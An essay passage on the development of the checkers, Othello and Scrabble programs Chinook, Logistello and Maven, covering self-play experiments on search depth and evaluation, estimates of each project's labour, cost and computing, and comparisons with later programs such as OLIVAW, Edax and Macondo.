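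*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviewed earlier experiments in which chess programs played against themselves. Most had between 16 and 80 games per match, too few to measure how much an extra ply of search was worth. Heinz estimated that showing that the gain from deeper search is shrinking takes at least 1,000 games per match. Showing that one version is better than another takes far fewer, because it requires judging only one match result.

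### Search depth in checkers

In the early chess experiments, each extra ply added roughly 200 rating points, which corresponds to scoring about 76% against the shallower version. The gain did not clearly decline up to nine ply. Heinz later played 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6 at depths up to 12 ply and did find a decline. As both versions searched deeper, the one with the extra ply won less often and drew more often.

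Chinook searched much deeper than that, and its team played versions against each other whose search depths differed by two ply. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) argue that at some point searching deeper is no longer worth the extra computation, and that checkers was already close to that point. They describe their evidence as anecdotal.

The checkers programmer Martin Fierz recalls in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994* (2003) that the team played only 40 games at each pair of depths, with a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such matches is about 8 points, so if the deeper version scored 60% at one depth and 55% at the next, the true gain might have been the same.

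The team's conclusion was probably still right. Fierz repeated the experiment with another checkers program in much longer matches and got the same result, this time with statistical significance.

ChessBase's *Perfection in checkers* claims that Chinook played better when it searched 19 ply than when it searched 21 or 23. This would mean that deeper search made it play worse, not just that the benefit shrank. The account is second-hand, and matches of 40 games could easily produce such a result by chance.

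Fierz suspects that endgame databases explain much of the decline. Once a program's search reaches its database, the program cannot make a losing move. A deeper search reaches the database earlier in the game, which leaves fewer moves where searching even deeper could prevent a mistake.

Suppose a program has a 2% chance of a losing mistake on each move outside the database, and deeper search halves this to 1%. Over 20 such moves, the chance of at least one losing mistake falls from 33% to 18%. Over four moves, it falls only from 8% to 4%. The same improvement in search therefore prevents far fewer losses when the program reaches its database sooner. Fierz did not expect the same effect in chess, where programs rarely reach their databases so early.

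The experiment is also evidence of how much Chinook gained from its expensive hardware. The 1994 machine had about ten times the computing power of the 1992 one and searched roughly two ply deeper. If two extra ply added little strength at that level, the faster machine did not make Chinook much stronger.

A faster machine could still have changed individual games. In the fifth game of the 1992 match, Chinook chose a losing move, and a few more minutes of search would have found the draw. Schaeffer writes that a computer twice as fast would have saved the game, but he dismisses this argument as silly because enough extra search would correct any mistake.

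Search depth also matters more to some checkers programs than to others. In *Effect of Look-Ahead Depth in Evolutionary Checkers* (2012), researchers evolved players at several search depths, had them play each other at different depths, and found that looking further ahead was important. This is compatible with the Chinook result, since an extra ply can help a lot at shallow depths and less at deeper ones.

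### Knowledge in checkers

Before the 1992 match, Treloar revised Chinook's knowledge of checkers, and the team tested the new version against the one that had played the grandmaster Asa Long. The new version scored 53.5%. Schaeffer says the result was not significant but showed there was room for improvement.

He does not say how many games they played. If a fraction *D* of the games are draws and the versions are equally strong, the 95% margin of error over *n* games is

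1.96 × √((1 − *D*) / 4*n*)

With no draws, a score of 53.5% becomes significant only after about 780 games. If four games in five were drawn, about 160 would be enough. The team may have made a real improvement, but they could not tell it from luck with this test.

The tactical table and the simpler patterns cut major evaluation errors by 75%. Many of those errors would never have affected the choice of move, though others might have cost a game. Without a match between versions with and without the table, we can't tell how much this improved the program's play.

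In 1991 Schaeffer and colleagues attributed Chinook's strength largely to brute-force methods. By 1993 they thought further progress would have to come from elsewhere, and they put much of their effort into knowledge, the opening book and the databases. They changed all three together between 1992 and 1994, so the better results of 1994 do not show how much each one contributed.

### Fitting weights in Othello

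Buro's tests were better controlled. For the 1995 paper, Buro took the same 13 features and the same training positions and fitted the weights in three ways:

- Fisher's linear discriminant finds the weighted sum that best separates won positions from lost ones. It works best if the features follow a bell curve.
- The quadratic discriminant also multiplies features together, so the effect of one can depend on another.
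- Logistic regression converts a weighted sum *s* into a probability of winning, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and makes no assumption about bell curves.

Each pair of versions played 200 games. They started from 100 nearly even positions and played each one twice with the colours reversed. The positions had to be close to even because, if one side is already winning, the stronger and weaker versions will each win once and the score will be 50%. Buro also gave the weaker versions extra time to see how much they needed to catch up:

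| Match | Minutes per side | Score of the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic vs quadratic | 30 and 30 | 61.8% |
| Fisher vs quadratic | 30 and 30 | 59.8% |
| Logistic vs Fisher | 30 and 30 | 55.3% |
| Logistic vs Fisher | 30 and 36 | 49.0% |
| Fisher vs quadratic | 30 and 38 | 49.5% |
| Logistic vs quadratic | 30 and 38 | 54.8% |
| Logistic vs quadratic | 30 and 45 | 50.5% |

Under Buro's conservative test, only scores above 59% were significant, so the quadratic version was clearly the weakest, but logistic regression's advantage over Fisher's method might have been luck. To match logistic regression, Fisher's method would have needed about 20% more computing time and the quadratic version about 50% more.

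The quadratic formula was more complicated and slowed the search by about 20%. Even with a quarter more time to make up for this, it scored only about 45% against logistic regression. Buro checked the training data and found that the features varied together in almost the same way in won and lost positions, so the quadratic terms added almost nothing.

The new evaluation function of 1997 made a much larger difference. Buro kept the same patterns and training examples but fitted all the weights together. The old and new versions then played a series of 140-game tournaments at fixed depths. These are the old version's scores at five of the nine depths:

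| Depth of the new version | 1 ply | 3 ply | 5 ply | 7 ply | 9 ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version at the same depth | 34% | 32% | 34% | 26% | 32% |
| Old version one ply deeper | 59% | 46% | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| Old version two ply deeper | 83% | 70% | 61% | 48% | 54% |

At the same depth, the new version scored about 69% on average against the old one. The old version more than made up the difference with one extra ply when the new version looked one ply ahead, but it needed about two extra ply when the new version looked seven or more ahead.

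Buro equates his estimate of two ply with about a tenfold increase in computing speed. That fits a well-ordered alpha-beta search, which takes about ten times as long for every two additional ply when there are ten legal moves per turn.

The tournaments also show that deeper search helps less and less in Othello. Two extra ply raised the old version's score by 49 points at the shallowest depth but by only 22 at the deepest. The new evaluation's advantage at equal depth stayed roughly the same, so that advantage equaled the gain from more extra ply as both versions searched deeper.

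Knowledge can make up for even more search when the opposing program lacks basic knowledge. Buro's 1995 paper cites an experiment by Moriarty and Miikkulainen in which a neural network looking one ply ahead won 70% of its games against a program looking three ply ahead. The network had learned about mobility during training, while the other program had no features for it.

### Larger patterns and selective search

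More knowledge helped Logistello only if the program could use it quickly. After the match with Murakami, Buro tried three patterns of 16 squares each. The first ways of storing them slowed the program by about 45%, and the extra knowledge did not make up for the lost speed. With a faster lookup method, a single large pattern slowed the program by only 11%. The improved version scored 55.8% against the old one over 434 games at ten minutes per side.

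Using all three patterns slowed the program by 20% and lowered its score from 55.8% to 54.3%. That drop is too small to mean much, but the second and third patterns did not help noticeably. Buro then gave the version with one large pattern less time than its opponent. It scored 52.2% with eight minutes against ten and 48.5% with seven, so it matched its opponent when it searched about two thirds as many positions. The pattern therefore helped about as much as a 50% increase in computing speed.

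The changes to the search had larger effects. ProbCut, which uses a shallow search to decide whether a deep one is worth running, scored 74% over 70 games against a version that searched every move to the full depth. The 95% interval runs from about 64% to 84%, so the improvement was real despite the small number of games. Multi-ProbCut scored 72% against ProbCut over 140 games.

| Change to Logistello | Games | Score of the improved version | Equivalent computing speed |
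|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression instead of the quadratic method | 200 | 61.8% | 1.5 times |
| One 16-square pattern added | 434 | 55.8% | 1.5 times |
| All weights fitted together | 140 at each depth | about 69% | about 10 times |
| ProbCut instead of full-width search | 70 | 74% | no figure |
| Multi-ProbCut instead of ProbCut | 140 | 72% | no figure |
| Multi-ProbCut instead of full-width search | no figure | about 80% | 25 times |

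ProbCut works better when the evaluation function is more reliable, because shallow searches then predict deep ones more accurately. The two improvements may therefore overlap, so multiplying the factors of 10 and 25 would not show that Buro made Logistello 250 times as efficient.

Each of them was still worth more than the hardware improvements of those years. Multi-ProbCut alone was worth about seven times as much as Logistello's change of computer between 1993 and 1997. Keyano's third place in Paderborn, on a much more powerful machine than Logistello's, also suggests that hardware mattered less.

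The experiments provide less evidence about the effect of data. Buro used the same training examples for the old and new evaluations, so the gain came from fitting them better. He could not have fitted over a million weights without millions of positions, but none of these tournaments varied only the amount of data. Half as many games might have produced an almost equally strong program.

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, explain that a program would need no search if its knowledge were perfect, and no knowledge if it could search to the end of the game. Real programs need some of each. The experiments in checkers and Othello suggest that by the mid-1990s, a faster computer was a poor substitute for better evaluation or a more selective search in both programs.

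### The missing measurements for Maven

It is harder to say what made Maven strong. Sheppard does not report Maven's scores with and without the tile values, or how many points or wins simulation added. *World-championship-caliber Scrabble* says that the techniques that succeeded in chess and similar games do not work in Scrabble, so we can't use results from Logistello or Chinook to estimate these effects either.

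A controlled test of simulation would have needed many games. If simulation was worth ten points a game and luck gave the final margin a standard deviation of 100 points, the illustrative figure used earlier, Maven would win about 54% of its games against a version without simulation. Detecting this advantage would take about 600 games from wins alone, or about 400 from the average margin, which contains more information. Maven's 25 match games against people in 1997 and 1998 could not have shown a gain of this size.

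Maven used simulation in its 1998 match with Logan, and an analysis of the match found that it lost about nine points a game through mistakes. By that analysis, perfect play would have gained it only roughly nine more points a game. This does not show how many points Maven would have lost without simulation.

Appel and Jacobson's program succeeded without tile values or simulation, which is indirect evidence that the simplest parts, the dictionary and the move generator, contributed most of a Scrabble program's strength. Its opponents were not champions, though, and a few points a game matter much more against champions. The evidence supports crediting these two parts with a large share of the strength, but it doesn't show how much the tile values, the simulation and the endgame search each added.

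### Why automatic tuning worked in Othello first

None of the automatic methods that the Chinook team tried could match its hand-set weights. Logistello also began with a handful of features that Buro weighted by hand, but he later switched to statistical methods. He writes that each change to the evaluation function made it significantly faster and more accurate. But his published tournaments compare different automatic methods, so they don't measure how much better the learned weights were than the hand-set ones.

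The number of weights was not the obstacle, since Logistello had far more than Chinook. Several other differences probably mattered more.

One difference between Othello and checkers is how much information a game's result provides. Only about 5% of Buro's example Othello positions were labeled as draws, and from 1997 he could use the final difference in discs, which distinguishes a narrow win from a crushing one. Strong checkers players draw most of their games, and a win has no margin. Learning from checkers results would therefore mean labeling most positions as draws, including many in which one player had a clear advantage and failed to use it.

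The choice of training games may have made this worse. Buro had made sure that his training games contained serious mistakes, while the published checkers literature was mostly expert play.

Another common approach ignores game results and adjusts the weights until the program chooses the same moves as experts. However, the experts' choices do not determine the scale of the scores. If an evaluation function gives two moves +3 and +5, doubling every score and adding ten changes them to +16 and +20, and the program still prefers the second move.

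This does no harm if the search compares only positions from one phase of the game. But Chinook used different weights in four phases, and a search can end in more than one of them. If one line ends at +5 in the third phase and another at +8 in the fourth, the program should prefer the second. With the doubled scale in the third phase only, it prefers the first. Buro's method predicted the result of the game, so its scores were comparable across phases. He describes the Chinook team's solution to the problem as ad hoc and specific to checkers.

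Buro's patterns also suited Othello well, while some of Chinook's hand-written features contained errors. Changing a faulty feature's weight can limit the damage without fixing the error.

These explanations are partly guesswork, because nobody tried each program's methods on the other. Certain methods failed with the features and data the Chinook team had, but checkers may still have been suited to automatic tuning.

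### What a program cannot learn by playing itself

A match between two versions of a program is a good test of the part that differs, but it will not reveal a weakness that both share and neither can exploit. Sheppard writes that self-play makes a program more consistent with itself but will not reveal that a fundamental process is missing. It took games against people to expose Maven's weak endgame and the evaluation error behind Chinook's loss to Cravens.

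Self-play may also exaggerate the value of an improvement. A program playing a copy of itself that searches two ply less evaluates positions in the same way as its opponent but looks further ahead. A human opponent has different strengths and will sometimes understand a position that neither version can. Heinz notes that researchers had not settled how far rating differences from self-play carry over to other opponents. The figure of 25 times for Multi-ProbCut therefore measures efficiency against an ordinary version of Logistello, and we can't convert it into an expected score against Murakami.

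Test conditions leave out parts of a real match. Buro started the 1995 games from prepared positions and switched off the program's learning. This made the comparison of weights fairer, but it excluded the opening book's ability to avoid repeating a loss. A test that began after the opening would also have missed the weakness that made Chinook lose three games to Tinsley in 1992.

Some useful features would look worthless in self-play. Chinook's method of choosing difficult draws helped it beat Oldbury, but another copy of Chinook with the same databases would have known the right replies and drawn those games.

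## Adding up the labour, money and computing

Schaeffer, Buro and Sheppard left few records of their hours or spending, so most of the totals below are estimates. Each total runs from the start of the project to the match that gives the best evidence of the program's strength: August 1994 for Chinook, August 1997 for Logistello and July 1998 for Maven. The totals for Logistello and Maven may be too high, because both programs probably passed the best humans before those dates. Chinook may have needed another year or two to do so, which would make its total slightly low.

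### Labour

Propp's "tens of thousands of hours" for Schaeffer, Bryant, Lake and Lu means at least 20,000 hours, or ten person-years at 2,000 hours a year. But the phrase is imprecise, and it leaves out Treloar and everyone else who worked on the program.

If the seven contributors Schaeffer counted in 1991 had given an average of a quarter of their time from June 1989 to August 1994, they would have put in about nine person-years. Estimating each person's share separately gives a similar answer:

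| Contributor | Years on the project | Assumed share of working time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer | 5.2 | 40–75% | 2.1–3.9 |
| Lake | 3 | 50–100% | 1.5–3.0 |
| Lu | 4 | 25–50% | 1.0–2.0 |
| Bryant | 2 | 25–50% | 0.5–1.0 |
| Treloar | 3 | 25–50% | 0.8–1.5 |
| Culberson, Szafron, Knight and Sutphen together | | | 0.5–1.5 |
| Total | | | 6.4–12.9 |

The shares are guesses. Schaeffer had teaching and other research to do, but he also worked on Chinook full time for six months. Lake's three years start in 1991 because he is not in the acknowledgements of Schaeffer's article from that year.

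The table gives the four people Propp counted between five and ten person-years, so his minimum of ten is at the top of that range. They may have worked more than 40 hours a week. The best guess for the total is 12 person-years, which is Propp's minimum plus about two for the others. The low estimate is 6, from the table. The high estimate is 18, which takes Propp's phrase to mean 30,000 hours and adds three person-years for the others.

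The size of the program provides another check on the labour estimate. COCOMO, a standard formula from 1981 for small software teams, puts the labour at 2.4 × *L*^1.05 person-months, where *L* is the number of lines of code in thousands. Chinook's 50,000 lines give 146 person-months, or about 11 person-years at the formula's 152 hours a month. The close agreement is partly luck, since research code needs less documentation than commercial software and the formula does not include the work on the opening book.

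The team did most of this work after Chinook was already very strong. According to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, Chinook won the Computer Olympiad in 1989, about ten weeks after Schaeffer began the playing program. Even three people working full time could have put in only 0.6 person-years by then. When Chinook finished second to Tinsley a year later, seven people working a quarter to half time would have put in two to four person-years. The other eight to ten went into closing the gap with Tinsley. Some of that work also served the team's aim of solving checkers, and there is no good way to divide it between the two.

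Buro's hours are harder to estimate. The match with Murakami came 5.6 years after the start of 1992. If Othello took between a quarter and three quarters of his working time over that period, he spent 1.4 to 4.2 person-years on it. The best guess is three person-years, including a little for colleagues' help. If Logistello was already better than the champions by the end of 1995, the estimate falls to about two.

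The first version of Maven took an estimated 0.5 to 1.25 person-years. This counts the "several man-months" Sheppard spent typing in the dictionary as three to six, and allows three to nine more for programming. The programming allowance is generous, given that Appel and Jacobson's program had 1,500 lines, but Maven also needed its tile values fitted.

He then improved Maven on and off for 12 years. If that took between a twentieth and a fifth of his time, it adds 0.6 to 2.4 person-years. The total is between one and four person-years, with a best guess of two. If Sheppard is right that the 1986 version already evaluated plays better than the champions did, about one person-year was enough.

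### Money

The cost of a project like Chinook depends heavily on what is counted. The team itself spent little cash. Adding a fair rent for the borrowed computers roughly doubles the total, and adding everyone's time at market wages makes it several times larger again.

We can only estimate the size of Schaeffer's research grant, OGP-8173. The awards database of the Canadian research council, NSERC, starts with the 1991–92 fiscal year, so it omits the project's first two years. The council's main programme for individual researchers paid out about C$281 million across 9,012 grants in 1992–93, an average of C$31,000. McMaster University's record of a computer science grant from the same council, *Formal specification of concurrent and distributed computing systems*, lists C$40,000 for two years from April 1991.

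Five years at C$20,000 to C$31,000 a year would total US$80,000 to US$125,000, assuming an exchange rate of 80 US cents to the Canadian dollar. Schaeffer's grant may have been larger than average, and the team had other support, but the grant probably also paid for research unrelated to checkers. A best guess for the cash spent on Chinook is $120,000, with a range of $40,000 to $250,000.

In 1991 Schaeffer asked sponsors for $100,000 a year, which gives a rough ceiling on the Chinook team's spending. Five years at that rate would have come to $500,000. The team was presumably spending much less, since he described projects that were on hold for lack of resources. Prize money made little difference. Chinook's share of the 1992 purse was $4,000, and in 1994 the winner was due $8,000 and the loser $5,000.

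The team only borrowed its two Silicon Graphics machines, so their full price overstates the cost of the computing. Schaeffer valued the 1992 machine at $300,000, and the 1994 one was worth $500,000. Together that is more than six times the estimated cash spending. If a machine loses its value over four years, a month's use of both is worth $800,000 / 48, or about $17,000. Two months with each would be worth about $33,000, and six months about $100,000.

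Silicon Graphics also got something in return. In 1991 Schaeffer had written that a sponsor might gain publicity, a chance to show off its hardware, the right to market the program, and the research results. He added that the research results had not been much of a selling point.

Building the endgame databases took an estimated 20 workstation-years, within a range of 10 to 50, since a single workstation would have taken decades to compute the eight-piece set. Assuming a workstation with plenty of memory cost $15,000, again spread over four years, this comes to $75,000. The actual cost to the owners was much lower, because many of the machines would otherwise have been idle.

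The labour estimates for all three programs use an assumed rate of $60,000 per person-year, including benefits, with a range of $40,000 to $80,000. This rate is meant to reflect what it would have cost to hire people for the work in the mid-1990s. The actual wage bill was probably lower, since students did some of the work on Chinook and Buro was a student until 1994.

Some of Chinook's grant money must have paid assistants whose time is already in the labour figure. To avoid counting them twice, the full cost below includes only half of the cash:

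$720,000 (labour) + $60,000 (half the cash) + $108,000 (borrowed computing) = $888,000

Logistello and Maven are simpler. Buro needed a PC for the match, plus roughly four machine-years of computing beforehand, worth perhaps $10,000. Sheppard probably bought several ordinary computers over 12 years. The best guesses, with ranges in brackets, are:

| US dollars | Chinook | Logistello | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
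| Cash | 120,000 (40,000–250,000) | 5,000 (1,000–20,000) | 10,000 (5,000–20,000) |
| Cash and borrowed computing | 230,000 (95,000–540,000) | 15,000 (5,000–50,000) | 10,000 (5,000–20,000) |
| Full cost, with labour | 890,000 (315,000–1.9 million) | 195,000 (65,000–370,000) | 130,000 (45,000–340,000) |
| Full cost in 2026 dollars | 2.0 million (0.7–4.1 million) | 430,000 (140,000–810,000) | 290,000 (100,000–750,000) |

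The last row is the full cost multiplied by 2.2, roughly the factor by which US consumer prices have risen since the mid-1990s. Prices have about tripled since 1986, so this understates Maven's earliest costs. The ranges are wider than they need to be because each end assumes that all the guesses are wrong in the same direction.

Labour makes up about four fifths of Chinook's full cost and more than nine tenths of the other two programs', so mistakes about hours and wages matter far more than mistakes about computers. The exception is how the two loaned Silicon Graphics machines are counted. Anyone who had to buy them would have needed about $1.7 million to repeat the Chinook project, or $3.6 million in 2026 dollars.

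Sheppard may have recovered the cost of Maven by selling it. At $75 a copy, he would have needed to sell 1,600 copies to cover two person-years of labour, not counting production costs. That is a lot for a program aimed at serious Scrabble players, but Hasbro's payment may have covered any shortfall.

### Computing

Processor clock cycles are a crude common unit for comparing computers this different. We count them by multiplying the clock speed by the number of processors and the running time. A cycle on an early Macintosh did much less work than one on a Pentium Pro, so only differences of about ten times or more mean much.

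At 160,000 positions a second, Logistello could examine 288 million positions in 30 minutes. The IBM chess computer Deep Blue examined more than 200 million positions a second, according to *Frequently asked questions about the match*, so it could have examined as many in a second and a half. Murakami and Logistello each had two hours per game, enough for Logistello to examine about 1.15 billion positions. At 200 MHz, two hours is 1.4 × 10^12 processor cycles.

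In 1994 Chinook ran on 16 processors of 150 MHz each, a total of 2.4 billion cycles a second. At tournament speed it had an hour for a game of 30 moves, or 8.6 × 10^12 cycles. The 1992 machine would have run a tenth as many. Maven needed the least, about 2 × 10^11 cycles, assuming a 150 MHz computer and 25 minutes for a game, the usual limit in North American tournaments.

The work done beforehand was far larger for Chinook and Logistello:

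| Preparation | Assumptions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Chinook's endgame databases | 20 workstation-years at 20 million cycles a second | 1.3 × 10^16 |
| Checking Chinook's opening book | 60,000 positions at two minutes each on the 1992 machine | 1.7 × 10^15 |
| Logistello's training games | 15,000 hours at the equivalent of 57 MHz | 3 × 10^15 |
| Fitting Logistello's weights | 30 hours at 333 MHz | 4 × 10^13 |
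| Logistello's opening book | 23,000 games at one hour each and 100 MHz | 8 × 10^15 |
| Training Maven's tile values | one day at 8 MHz | 7 × 10^11 |

The computer speed used for the databases comes from Schaeffer's 1991 article, where he wrote that the databases then under construction would need years on a workstation running 20 million instructions a second. In the table, each instruction counts as one cycle. The figure for checking the opening book is consistent with the several months the team reported, since 60,000 two-minute searches take 83 days.

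On these figures, Chinook and Logistello each used a little over 10^16 cycles of computing beforehand. Buro did much of his preparation several years later, when each machine was far faster, so the totals are close despite Chinook's reputation as the supercomputer project and Logistello's as the one that ran on a PC. The estimate for Logistello's opening book could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way, so it isn't clear which program used more. A modern desktop with 16 cores at 4 GHz would run the cycles for Chinook's databases in a little over two days.

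A count of processor cycles omits memory, which limited Chinook more than processing time did. In 1991 Schaeffer thought the database work would need a machine with more than a gigabyte of memory. Lake's method of dividing the databases into slices removed that need but required more programming, so some of Chinook's labour replaced hardware the team did not have.

Training Maven took less than a ten-thousandth as much computing as either of the other programs, or about as much as playing three tournament games took in 1998. Sheppard also used Maven for years to analyse positions, often overnight. Even if that brought Maven's total to 10^15 cycles, the total would be a tenth of what Logistello used.

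Much of the work on Chinook's databases also came after it was already one of the best players in the world. *Project Milestones* lists seven million positions for the four-piece databases of 1989 and 444 billion for the eight-piece set, which it dates to 1994. It lists 2.5 million for the six-piece databases of 1990, presumably a slip for 2.5 billion, since the smaller set already had seven million. If so, Chinook had at most about 0.6% of the eventual positions when it finished second in the 1990 US championship. If the work grew in proportion to the number of positions, the databases it had by then took less than 10^14 cycles. At the 1994 match with Tinsley, Chinook used a third of the full set.

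### What the totals leave out

Schaeffer worked on chess programs for ten years before he started Chinook. He learned to write one by translating RIBBIT, a strong program by Ron Hansen, from FORTRAN into a newer programming language. If chess took a third to a half of his time from January 1979 to May 1989, it adds three to five person-years to the total. A team of beginners has to do at least some of this work unless it can hire an experienced games programmer. Inventing such programs from nothing would take much more work, since it would include Samuel's work and the chess research that followed.

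The programmers also relied on knowledge that other people had written down. Chinook's opening book drew on published checkers analysis, much of it from Bryant's library. If building that library took one or two person-years, Chinook's total rises from 12 person-years to 13 or 14. Sheppard copied an existing dictionary. These inputs were easy to obtain for established games, but their absence would matter a great deal in a field without a literature or an agreed word list. Buro's method is a better guide to such a field, because Logistello generated its own games.

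The totals also leave out unpaid expert help, such as Tiekert's to Sheppard. Paying for that help would not have cost much, since an expert who gave two hours a week for five years would add only a quarter of a person-year. But few people know enough to help, and some of them may refuse. Strong opponents are just as scarce. Schaeffer complained in 1991 that top players were hard to get without paying them, and Chinook depended on Tinsley's willingness to play.

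Staging the matches also cost money. In London the organisers put Tinsley up in a five-star hotel, and Schaeffer describes an animated board that a Silicon Graphics employee built for the audience. Most of this went towards showing how strong Chinook was, so it does not belong in the cost of developing the program. The distinction is not perfect, because games against good players also exposed bugs that the team then fixed.

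Another omission is the cost of providing large computers for teams to borrow. Schaeffer later helped to set up shared computing for researchers in Alberta, and the University of Alberta puts the infrastructure built in the late 1990s at $20 million. A project that uses idle time on such machines pays almost nothing, but only because someone else has paid for them. This matters for a team outside a university or a large company.

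These figures come from three projects that succeeded. Suppose four teams each spend three person-years on a game and only one passes the champions. The winner spent three person-years, but the four teams together spent 12. The lower figure is right for someone who already knows which approach works. Someone deciding whether to start without that knowledge should expect to need more than the winner did.

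### Which figures are documented

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work by four of Chinook's builders | tens of thousands of hours | documented by Propp, but imprecise |
| Contributors to Chinook by 1991 | seven | documented by Schaeffer |
| Typing in Maven's dictionary | several months | documented by Sheppard |
| Labour on Chinook | 12 person-years (6–18) | estimated from Propp's figure and assumed shares of time |
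| Labour on Logistello | 3 person-years (1.5–4) | estimated from dates alone |
| Labour on Maven | 2 person-years (1–4) | estimated, apart from the typing |
| Value of Chinook's match computers | $300,000 and about $500,000 | documented |
| Rental value of those computers | $33,000 | estimated, assuming two months with each |
| Cash spent on Chinook | $120,000 | estimated from typical grants |
| Cost of a person-year | $60,000 | assumed |
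| Full costs in 2026 dollars | $2.0 million, $430,000 and $290,000 | estimated |
| Logistello's speed | 160,000 positions a second | documented by Buro |
| Logistello's training games | 10,000–20,000 hours | calculated from Buro's figures |
| Chinook's database computing | 1.3 × 10^16 cycles | estimated, probably within a factor of three |
| Logistello's opening-book computing | 8 × 10^15 cycles | estimated from the number of games |
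| Time to train Maven | one day | documented by Sheppard, with an assumed clock speed for the cycle count |

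## What other teams needed in the same three games

Chinook took an estimated 12 person-years, Logistello three and Maven two. Other teams worked on the same games earlier or later, with different computers and different published work to build on. Comparing the teams shows how much the work required depended on when a team did it.

### Earlier attempts

Samuel worked on his checkers program on and off for more than two decades, during which it lost eight games to Hellman and Oldbury. According to Schaeffer and Lake, Samuel admitted in private correspondence that he had no idea how to make it good enough to compete with the world champion.

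In the late 1970s, a team at Duke University led by Eric Jansen wrote the first checkers program that could beat masters. In May 1977 their program, PAASLOW, lost a friendly match to the grandmaster Elbert Lowder with one win, two losses and two draws. It won its one game after recovering from a lost position. Only three games were decisive, so the score is weak evidence that Lowder was stronger, and PAASLOW may have been close to his level 12 years before work on Chinook began. The team accepted a $5,000 challenge match against Tinsley but then decided not to play.

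Two commercial PC programs, Martin Bryant's Colossus and Gil Dodgen's Checkers, got further, and by 1996 both ranked among the top twenty players in the world. Colossus had some help from the Alberta team's six-piece endgame database. Even so, by the mid-1990s a programmer with a PC could build a checkers program stronger than most human players. Much of the extra work on Chinook went into closing the small gap between the top twenty and Tinsley.

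In Othello, the leading early programs came from Carnegie Mellon University. In a 1981 report, Paul Rosenbloom described IAGO as a world-championship-level program. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's page on Othello, IAGO combined four weighted measures: the stability of edge discs, the stability of other discs, the moves a player had now and the moves that might open up later. In 1986, Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan followed with BILL, which relied more on precomputed tables. In 1988 they published a statistical method for learning how to combine features.

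IAGO and BILL lacked Logistello's million separately fitted weights and its selective search. Buro found that BILL played only about as well as Logistello did when looking three ply ahead. He presumably ran both programs on 1990s computers, so most of that gap came from better methods rather than faster machines.

### Later programs and what they inherited

The best Othello programs are now much stronger than any human, according to *Learning to Play*. In *OLIVAW*, Norelli and Panconesi (2021) name Saio, Zebra and Edax as the strongest programs and the ones top players use most for training. These programs work much like Logistello and calculate the last 20 to 30 moves exactly. Edax, an open-source program by Richard Delorme, also looks up its evaluations in tables.

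Experienced players consider Edax at least as strong as the best humans when it searches ten ply ahead, which means examining about two million positions per move. Takizawa measured its endgame speed at about 12 million positions a second per core for each gigahertz of clock speed. Edax may be slower in the middle of a game, but one modern core should still need well under a second per move. Logistello's 1997 computer would have taken about 12 seconds to examine two million positions.

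Checkers also has strong programs from outside universities. Ed Gilbert, who wrote the free program Kingsrow, found a ten-piece position in which a forced win takes 279 ply.

In Scrabble, a tournament player began Macondo as an attempt to reproduce Quackle and worked on it on and off for years. *Exhaustively solving Scrabble endgames using chess programming techniques* describes the work on its endgame search. The player gave up on copying Maven's B* search and used alpha-beta search instead. That version worked by early 2020 but ran out of memory on a difficult endgame from the 2019 US championship.

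Techniques from chess solved the problem:

- In 2022 a programmer with experience of chess and shogi (Japanese chess) had Macondo remember the best move in each position and try it first. Together with fixes to memory use, this made most complex endgames about twice as fast.
- Macondo then began storing the values of positions it had searched, as Chinook had done. This made many complex endgames 10 to 20 times as fast.
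- Running three searches at once with a shared store of positions made it up to three times as fast again.

Macondo could now solve the 2019 endgame in four and a half minutes. Earlier versions had taken many hours and left the programmer unsure of the answer. Most of this gain came from published chess methods, since computers did not get nearly that much faster in the three years or so that the work took.

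### An Othello program that taught itself

Antonio Norelli and Alessandro Panconesi, at Sapienza University in Rome, wanted to find out how cheaply a program could learn Othello without human knowledge. Their program, OLIVAW, follows the published design of AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program.

For each position, OLIVAW's neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. These guide a search of a few hundred positions, which produces better estimates. Training then adjusts the network to match the better estimates. The new network replaces the old one only if it wins significantly more often in a match between them.

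OLIVAW saved computing in two main ways. It learned from positions it had searched heavily as well as those it had played, which doubled the training data from each game. It also searched only 100 positions per move at first, when its play was poor anyway, and later increased this to 400. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 throughout.

The training run lasted 30 days on Google's free Colaboratory service and produced about 50,000 games. Nineteen people helped by running the program from their own Google accounts, some on their phones. Each game took 6 to 30 seconds, so the games took roughly 80 to 420 hours in total on a single graphics processor. Buro had needed 10,000 to 20,000 hours for a similar number of games.

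| Opponent | OLIVAW's version | Positions searched per move | OLIVAW's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Di Mattei, November 2018 | generation 14 | 1,000 | 1 win, 2 losses, 2 draws |
| Di Mattei, December 2018 | generation 18 | 1,000 | 4 wins |
| Michele Borassi, January 2019 | generation 20 | 1,000 | 1 win, 2 losses |
| Edax at ten ply | generation 20 | 1,000 | 3 points out of 10 |
| Edax at ten ply | generation 20 | 10,000 | 4.5 points out of 10 |

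Di Mattei became Italian champion in 2019 and ranked among the top 150 players in the world. The first match showed that OLIVAW was losing from winning positions in the last few moves. Norelli and Panconesi had been stopping many training games early to save time, and after the match they had OLIVAW play every training game to the end.

Borassi was a former world champion ranked in the top 50. In the deciding game, OLIVAW rated its chances highly until Borassi found the only move that avoided defeat. Borassi spent more than a third of the available time on that move.

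Three games are too few to show which of them was stronger. Norelli and Panconesi write that OLIVAW was not yet superhuman. The version that searched 10,000 positions per move might have been, since it nearly matched ten-ply Edax, but it never played a champion. OLIVAW came close to the level of the best human players on free computers, but there is no clear evidence that it surpassed them.

### Programs written by AI

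AI systems can now write game programs themselves. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested this in Othello and many other games in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They had a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, repeatedly edit a program's code and kept the versions that played best. The code combined a search method meant to work in any game with knowledge the model derived from each game's rules.

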